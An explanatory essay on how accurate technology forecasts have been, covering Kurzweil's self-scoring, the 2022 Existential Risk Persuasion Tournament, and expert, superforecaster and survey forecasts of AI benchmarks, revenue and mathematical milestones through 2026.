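| Cables are disappearing | Correct. Wireless links were spreading, and the prediction does not say that cables have already gone. | Wrong. Even in 2022, cables had not come close to disappearing. |
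| People use computer displays built into eyeglasses | Correct. Some soldiers used them, and firms had made them for consumers. | Wrong. Pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use cannot count. |
| Computers come in the sizes of rings, pins, credit cards and books | Essentially correct. Some music players were not much larger than a credit card. | Wrong. Only the book-sized ones existed, and the prediction required all four. |

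Luu aims to grade predictions as written, but clearly does so only for the prediction about sizes. Kurzweil's reading of the cables prediction is closer to its wording, because something can be disappearing long before it is gone. His reading of the eyeglasses prediction is also literally right, but on that reading the prediction was already true when he made it, which makes it almost worthless. Luu in effect required predictions to describe something new, a standard Kurzweil did not apply.

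Kurzweil's allowance for late arrivals explains little of the gap, despite the attention it gets. He used "essentially correct" mainly for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two, and without that category his score would still be 78%. He defends the allowance by noting that his critics expect these things to take decades or centuries, or never to happen. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil accepts that he would lose the bet if a computer first passed in 2033, but argues that his vision would still have been essentially correct. That is a fair point about who understood the technology better, but the date would still be wrong, and he claimed to predict dates too.

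Kurzweil's "partially correct" group is more doubtful. It includes his prediction that people would produce most text by dictating to a computer. He concedes that dictation did not account for most text in 2009, so the prediction was wrong on any yes-or-no scale.

The two scores also cover different lists. Kurzweil's 147 predictions were all for 2009, while many of those on the Wikipedia list were for 2019, when he expected household robots to be everywhere and computers to do most of the driving. So the gap between 86% and 7% overstates how differently the two men would score the same list.

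Other people's scores suggest why such a wide gap is possible. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). By Luu's count, only 3 had average ratings that round to "true", 32 had averages that round to "false", and the other 70 fell in between. Because two-thirds of the predictions were disputed or half right, a lenient scorer and a strict one can reach very different totals.

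Some of the failed predictions came true later. One reader who had graded the predictions commented under *Assessing Kurzweil* that speech recognition, live captions in glasses and everyday translation apps had only really arrived in the last few years. The reader also thought Kurzweil had predicted software much better than hardware and biology.

Other futurists who score themselves also do well. In Andy Hinesight's *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the author marked 66% of his own group's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. Lenient rules can also produce high scores when somebody else does the scoring. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were "at least partly" right. Albright's panel, which had no stake in the result and used a stricter rule, passed 45% of the forecasts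 it judged. Self-scoring doesn't always inflate a record, though. When Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a set of predictions from 2004, Yegge thought people were being too generous.

### How caution raises a hit rate

The economist Bryan Caplan has the highest score that Luu reports, having won all 23 of the bets whose results he has reported. Caplan waits for somebody to take an extreme position, then bets against it on precisely stated terms. In 2008, for example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won because Britain left a month after the deadline.

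These bets are better evidence than a list of easy predictions, because someone was willing to risk money on the other side of each one, mostly at even odds. But Caplan chose which bets to take, and his method cannot identify a major change until it has become very likely. A 100% record of this kind shows good judgement about which claims are exaggerated, not an ability to predict which new technology will succeed.

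Suppose experts are considering 100 possible inventions, 10 of which will arrive within 20 years. A sceptic predicts that none will arrive and is right about 90% of them. An enthusiast predicts that 20 will arrive, and 8 of those do. Only 40% of the enthusiast's picks come true, but the enthusiast is also right about 78 of the inventions left out, for an overall accuracy of 86%. The sceptic is more accurate but has found none of the 10 inventions that arrive, while the enthusiast has found 8. An investor who loses $1 million on each failure and makes $10 million on each success would do much better following the enthusiast.

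Bold forecasters don't automatically deserve credit for their correct predictions, because those may be the cautious ones. Luu found that the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be dull. For example, Kurzweil predicted that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse. He also predicted that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be widely used by 2019, but their use had already been growing slowly for years when he said so. Neither prediction depended on the accelerating progress behind his more radical forecasts.

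Pessimists have also made bold forecasts. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began, and that attempts to raise food production could only delay the disaster. This sceptical forecast about what agricultural technology could achieve failed, and Ehrlich changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in a later edition. Luu looked informally at well-known pessimists and concluded that they had been no more accurate than the optimists.

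Caution may explain part of experts' apparent advantage. Center for Inquiry (1997) compared old predictions by experts and psychics and found that the experts were more accurate. But the experts made fewer predictions and kept to their own fields, while the psychics covered science, politics and much else. One psychic predicted that an underground railway would run between Dallas and Chicago by 1992. A comparison like this cannot show how much of the experts' advantage came from knowledge and how much from choosing easier questions.

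### Early forecasts of artificial intelligence

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

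These examples come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue of forecasts that have failed or are still open. Like any list of failures, it gives no success rate, and it probably overstates how optimistic researchers were. In a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI even by 2014.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives two reasons why published AI forecasts would be biased toward early dates. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and predictions of imminent change are more likely to be published. By its rough estimate, the first effect could make the median forecast about two decades earlier, and the second less than a decade earlier.

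Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where a forecaster had given a range. The resulting dates were commonly fifty years apart. Two forecasts that far apart can't both be close to right, so many of the predictions must be badly wrong, whatever the true date.

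The predictions also clustered, with 34 of the 95 placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. This is suspicious because the predictions were made over six decades, and the expected date should have got closer as time passed. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. The data didn't support the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

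Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. The researchers had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so several people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

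Armstrong then compared forecasters by occupation. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups were small, but the people working most directly on human-level AI were the most enthusiastic about reaching it soon. The comparison does not measure whether their predictions were right.

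### Agreement on computing, conflict over expertise

The most consistent finding is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other technologies. Albright, Fye and Kott each found this using different rules for judging accuracy and forecasts from different sources. The studies also agree to some extent that social and economic consequences are harder to predict than inventions. Wise found this directly, and in the Mullins study forecasts about the economy were less accurate than those on any other subject.

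The studies disagree most about expertise. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical knowledge and unrelated to knowledge of the specific field. Luu concluded nearly the opposite, finding that the accurate forecasters in his review, such as Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subjects in depth, while the futurists mostly had a superficial understanding of theirs.

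Luu's evidence is weaker on this point. He took the futurists from an existing list but chose the accurate forecasters from memory, after he knew how well they had done. This is a good way to learn what successful forecasters have in common, but it leaves out knowledgeable people who failed. Luu mentions some of these people himself. The physicist Michio Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years, yet only 3% of his predictions were right in the part of his book that Luu scored. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, had excellent information about the industry and said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

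The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Wise compared experts with other people, while Mullins compared expert opinion with trends and found the trends more accurate. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, likewise concluded from a set of case studies that models did better than expert judgement. Experts could know more than the public and still predict less accurately than an extrapolated trend, particularly about dates.

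That would also fit Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen. But experts may do well because they choose likelier events to predict, as the ones who outperformed the psychics seem to have done. All these researchers studied forecasts that people had chosen to make, so they could not separate knowledge of a field from skill at picking easy questions. Separating the two requires giving experts and outsiders the same questions at the same time.

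## The 2022 forecasting tournament: AI underestimated, clean energy overestimated

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 169 specialists and superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The main questions concerned dangers up to 2100, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The organisers also asked about much nearer events, including progress in several technologies, to learn whether people who forecast those well took a particular view of the distant dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. On those 38, both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in two climate technologies.

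### Four rounds of forecasting

Slightly more than half of the participants were superforecasters. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, explains in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that they had earned the title on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The experts studied one of the dangers or worked in a relevant industry. The organisers also surveyed members of the public for comparison.

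Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, debated the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other, and participants revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could change its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

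Everyone had to forecast the existential risks. For the 45 nearer topics, each person received a random selection and could answer more. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59 questions, so the figure of 172 presumably comes from counting a question separately for each date it covered.

The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable once the answers were known. They couldn't do this for 2050 or 2100, so for dates after 2030 they paid people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. When a whole group shares a mistake, this method pays whoever best predicts the mistake. The 38 resolved questions avoid this problem because their dates fell before 2030.

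Taking part in the tournament was hard work. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and often waiting more than a week for teammates to comment. Another reader notes that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had also attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were an unusual selection from their fields.

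Karger also admits that too few people answered the nearer questions both early and late in the tournament for the organisers to measure how discussion changed those forecasts. The results therefore show how accurate people were at the end, but not whether discussion made them more accurate.

### AI progress

Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY contains comprehension questions about long passages. The fourth was the question about gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

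| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, the squared error is 0.977², or about 0.95, for the superforecasters and 0.914², or about 0.84, for the experts. These are close even though the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely, because the Brier score improves only slightly when a forecast moves from "almost impossible" to "very unlikely" and the event then happens. If all four outcomes count as yes-or-no events, the average squared errors are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time.

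The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four events in the table, but neither group gave any of them more than a 50% chance. Because all four events happened, the comparison favours anyone who expects a lot of AI. A person who gave 90% to every AI milestone would have scored 0.01 on these four, and the table can't show how often that person would have been wrong on others.

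Superforecasters also underestimated spending on AI training. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is thought to have cost around $60 million to train.

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, but they had some warning that AI might advance quickly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises the teams' written arguments. Those who expected faster progress said that AI had recently been progressing faster than forecast. They also cited scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how AI models improve as developers use more data and computing power. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past, and that the scaling laws might stop holding.

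Another set of forecasts also appears to have underestimated AI progress. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. According to Sarma and colleagues, actual performance was at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible, and superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind were furthest off. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

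Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's predicted some of the same benchmarks, so their results are better evidence of a mistake about AI than of a mistake about technology in general. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI again, and by more than AI experts had.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Direct air capture, in which machines extract carbon dioxide from the air, removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

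Experts were more enthusiastic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who knew of this tendency in 2022 could have guessed which group would give the higher figure, but not which would be more accurate.

The errors are therefore hard to explain as one group's optimism about technology and the other's pessimism. If superforecasters were simply pessimists, they should have underestimated carbon capture as well. Individuals may still have been optimistic or pessimistic about everything, since these results describe groups. Each person saw only some of the questions, and the experts were specialists in the field concerned, so those who forecast AI did not necessarily forecast hydrogen. On risk, however, the Forecasting Research Institute did find consistency among individuals, as participants who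 gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks.

One possible explanation is that the questions measured different things. A single laboratory can set a new benchmark record, but capturing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide requires financing and building a lot of equipment and finding someone to pay for the result. An Open Philanthropy analysis of another forecasting tournament, on the website Metaculus, found a similar split within AI. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of research publication and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Perhaps people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast the resources and activity around it will grow. The $35 million forecast for a training run doesn't fit this pattern, because it was a forecast of investment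 and was too low.

Much of the contrast may have arisen because forecasters could not tell fast-improving technologies from slow ones. If three technologies improve by 10%, 50% and 90%, a forecaster who predicts 50% for each will be 40 points too high on the slowest, exactly right on the middle one and 40 points too low on the fastest. This forecaster is neither optimistic nor pessimistic on average, but anyone who picks out the biggest surprises will find errors in both directions. The institute chose AI and climate technology partly because they were surprising, so forecasters with moderate expectations of everything could have produced the same pattern.

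### Superforecasters against the alternatives

A few months before the tournament, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) separated three claims that people often treated as one: that top forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. The two writers thought that the best teams of forecasters probably did beat large crowds and simple statistical rules, but noted that serious interest in superforecasters came from reports that they beat experts.

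The tournament clearly supports only the claim about the public. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Both superforecasters and experts outperformed them.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. The experts' advantage on AI must have been offset by other questions, possibly those on hydrogen and carbon capture, so the groups could still differ widely on particular subjects. This is less surprising given the earlier research reviewed in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which found that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own fields and that skill at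 forecasting one subject does not necessarily carry over to another.

Questions about rare events favour "no change", so the failure of individuals in both groups to beat "no change" or the trend is less damning than it sounds. Suppose twenty events each have a 5% chance of happening within two years. If none happens, "no change" gets a perfect score of zero, and a forecaster who correctly said 5% every time gets a worse 0.0025. If one happens, which is what 5% implies on average, the forecaster wins only narrowly, with 0.0475 against 0.05 for "no change".

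On the Olympiad question, by contrast, "no change" did worse than either group. It gave an AI gold medal no chance, so its squared error was 1.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. The claim about simple models concerned teams, so the median is a fairer test of it than individual forecasts are, but even the median did not beat the trend.

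Taking the median of several forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low, because the errors cancel out. If three people forecast 2, 5 and 12 and the answer is 6, they miss by an average of 3.7, while their median misses by 1. If all three had been too low, the median would have been too low as well. The hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts were already medians, and they were still far off.

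### How much 38 questions can show

The 38 questions overlap, so they provide less evidence than 38 independent questions would. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, an average over *n* questions is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 38 questions, that is about 8 if the correlation is only 0.1 and about 3 if it is 0.3. Nobody has published the actual correlation, but it will be higher between two AI questions than between a question about AI and one about nuclear weapons.

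The forecasts in the AI table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because all four outcomes depended on AI models improving quickly. Someone who misjudged the pace of improvement would get every row wrong. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, only if the outcomes had been independent.

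Few AI experts answered some of the questions. By Hadshar's count, nine gave a date for advanced AI and only five estimated the probability of AGI by 2030. With five people, the median is the third-highest answer. Five AI experts also estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and their median was 25%. When 23 AI experts answered that question in a survey after the tournament, the median was 5%. The survey was unpaid, which may explain part of the drop, but so large a drop is a reason not to rely much on the 25% figure.

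The AI results refute the idea that forecasters always expect too much of new technology, since one clear counterexample is enough. The finding that superforecasters and experts performed equally well is less certain, because a comparison based on a small set of overlapping questions can easily miss a real difference.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range fears

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Hadshar reports estimates of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between these estimates and forecasters' short-range accuracy, so that accuracy does not show whom to believe.

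On average, experts were both more worried about AI than superforecasters and more accurate about it, which a person worried about AI might raise as an objection. But the institute's comparison covers individual accuracy on the resolved questions, which included nuclear weapons and renewable energy. A comparison limited to AI would be more relevant, though it would rest on a handful of questions whose outcomes shared a common cause.

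Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If worried and unworried participants make similar forecasts for 2024, their scores for that year can't show which group is right about 2100. Four months of discussion did not bring the two groups to agreement, despite payments for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades.

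Karger and other researchers later brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement about AI. The concerned group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. They then looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might change somebody's mind. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only one point. More of the tournament's own questions also resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which AI experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answer will be some evidence of who understood the pace of AI better, but the search for mind-changing questions suggests it would leave most of the disagreement about extinction in place.

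## Forecasts of AI progress for 2025 and 2026

Participants in the 2022 tournament, which closed a month before ChatGPT came out, underestimated AI progress. Several groups have since forecast AI one or two years ahead, knowing how fast it had been improving. Most of them still expected too little progress, although they overestimated a few things, including how much the public would worry about AI.

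### The AI Digest survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, according to the research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation.

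The respondents were mostly young professionals who expected fast progress. Of the 73% who had worked on or studied AI, four in five had done so for five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for the same milestone was 2047 among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Three-quarters of the respondents also saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

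Five of the questions concerned benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
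| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code an AI system starts with and 1 matches the level human experts reached, so the forecasters correctly expected AI to pass the experts. A few forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average the tasks allow. The actual score comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher.

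The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because some people answered the survey after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Even so, the question wasn't easy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 15 forecasters answering *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high.

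Respondents underestimated Cybench scores partly because many wrongly expected AI developers to avoid reporting high ones, which would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, arguing that developers were working hard to raise them and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the range. Epoch AI finds both of these arguments sound and isn't sure why the score stopped near 80%, since between them, models had solved 87% of the problems.

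The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those medians is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. On weapons, many respondents thought a model would have to devise a new threat for the higher rating to apply, but giving useful help to someone with basic training was enough. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

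Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hardly any real sceptics took part, so the comparison is between strong and milder enthusiasts.

### Revenue and public concern

Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion.

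The organisers had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, in which the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts total revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, which would give between $12.8 billion and $19.2 billion from the corrected base. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so even the top of that range is $11 billion too low.

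How much the old figure matters depends on how respondents used it. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times $4.7 billion. If respondents took $4.7 billion for the end-of-2024 figure and would have multiplied any base by 3.4, the correct base of $6.4 billion would have led them to forecast about $22 billion, which removes about 40% of the shortfall. But if they realised that the figure dated from August, they were allowing 16 months for that growth, or about 2.5 times a year. Growth of 2.5 times from $6.4 billion also gives $16 billion, so in that case the old figure explains none of the shortfall and respondents simply expected too little growth.

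Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, which would be much lower than annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve). Their written reasons show little sign of this. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue.

They made a larger proportional error about public concern, in the opposite direction. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual figure of about 0.6%, which was up from about 0.4%. A few people forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would make the public more concerned about AI. Others probably just picked a round number, which can easily produce a large proportional error when the true figure is below 1%.

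Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. She had misread the revenue question as asking for the 2025 total, which did come to roughly $17 billion, and at first she blamed her low forecast on that. She later realised that she must have produced the forecast by multiplying the base she was given, so the misreading hadn't affected it.

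Her errors don't fit a common view of AI forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Revenue grew faster than either group expected. It is an imperfect measure of usefulness because companies also pay for trials they later abandon, but it shows that customers wanted the products much more than these forecasters expected.

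### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The organisers of the 2022 tournament now run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel is a better test of sceptics than the AI Digest survey because its participants' views vary more. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The vast majority of forecasts predict far less progress than the heads of AI companies do.

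In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in August he joined the panel. In October 2026, he compared his forecasts and those of other groups with what had happened. The benchmark and revenue figures below all refer to forecasts for 2026 or the end of that year.

| Quantity | Forecast | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
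| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 33% on one problem set in late 2025; 53% by the end of 2025 on Todd's figures |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours; median superforecaster: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath figure of 40% matches the outcome of the AI Digest survey, which covered the benchmark's original three tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025, so FrontierMath scores from different dates don't always cover the same problems. Todd did not expect scores to reach 97% until 2030. Cotra's forecast of about 80% on the original tiers by the end of 2026 was also too low.

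Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel's experts forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. But the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems. Todd's higher figure may come from another set, since the benchmark's problems change over time.

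METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives AI models software tasks and records how long human experts take to do the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls below a chosen level. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel began its survey on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts were forecasting the longest horizon anyone would achieve by the end of the year, so the answer could not be lower than this result. Their forecast was less than 20 minutes above it, with nearly eight months of the year left.

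Forecasts about use at work were closer. Todd reports that most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of tasks at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. If tasks and hours are roughly comparable, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year to rise from 5.7% to 18%. Todd's own forecast of 12% by 2027 requires much faster growth, but he still thinks it is possible.

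Revenue is the only subject on which an enthusiast may have overestimated progress. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he now thinks this may prove too high. Cotra's median for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance each of less than $60 billion and more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached her median by July. Her range allowed for that, but readers cannot tell from a single figure, such as the superforecasters' $90 billion, how surprised the forecasters should have been.

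Todd says his benchmark forecasts were too low because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the faster and slower trends. This is reasonable for a single question, but across many questions that depend on the same trend, it produces errors in the same direction, because the trend either continues or it doesn't. His misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are therefore not independent. If the speed-up had faded, the same method would have made him look too enthusiastic on both.

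He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. Someone who expects it to gain the same number of points each year predicts 15% the next year and 25% two years after that, while someone who expects it to keep doubling predicts 20% and then 80%. A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, which may be why the AI Digest respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high after its score had passed 70%.

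According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI more than experts had, but superforecasters have since changed their minds the most. In the April and May 2026 survey, superforecasters' median date for an AI model with an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Among forecasts that assumed AGI would arrive before 2100, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

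The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also tracks how important the same people expected AI to be by 2040. They used a scale from 1 to 10, where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Over nine months, superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people changed their ratings very little. But unbiased forecasters would be expected to revise down about as much as up, so the increases suggest that the superforecasters, in particular, now think their earlier ratings were too low.

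### A Millennium Prize problem by 2054

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Those problems were chosen in 2000, and each carries a $1 million reward.

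According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how, in November, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. The researchers' median forecast for AI to solve such a problem was nearly 30 years, but it took less than two.

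They may have thought a solution could come that early. If they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2054, with the same chance each year until it arrived, they would have given it about a 4.5% chance of arriving within two years. That forecast would have had a squared error of 0.91.

The researchers' median forecast had not been moving earlier either. In the 2023 edition of the survey, the median for the same kind of problem was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later it was about four years further off. Different people may have answered the two surveys, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more sceptical.

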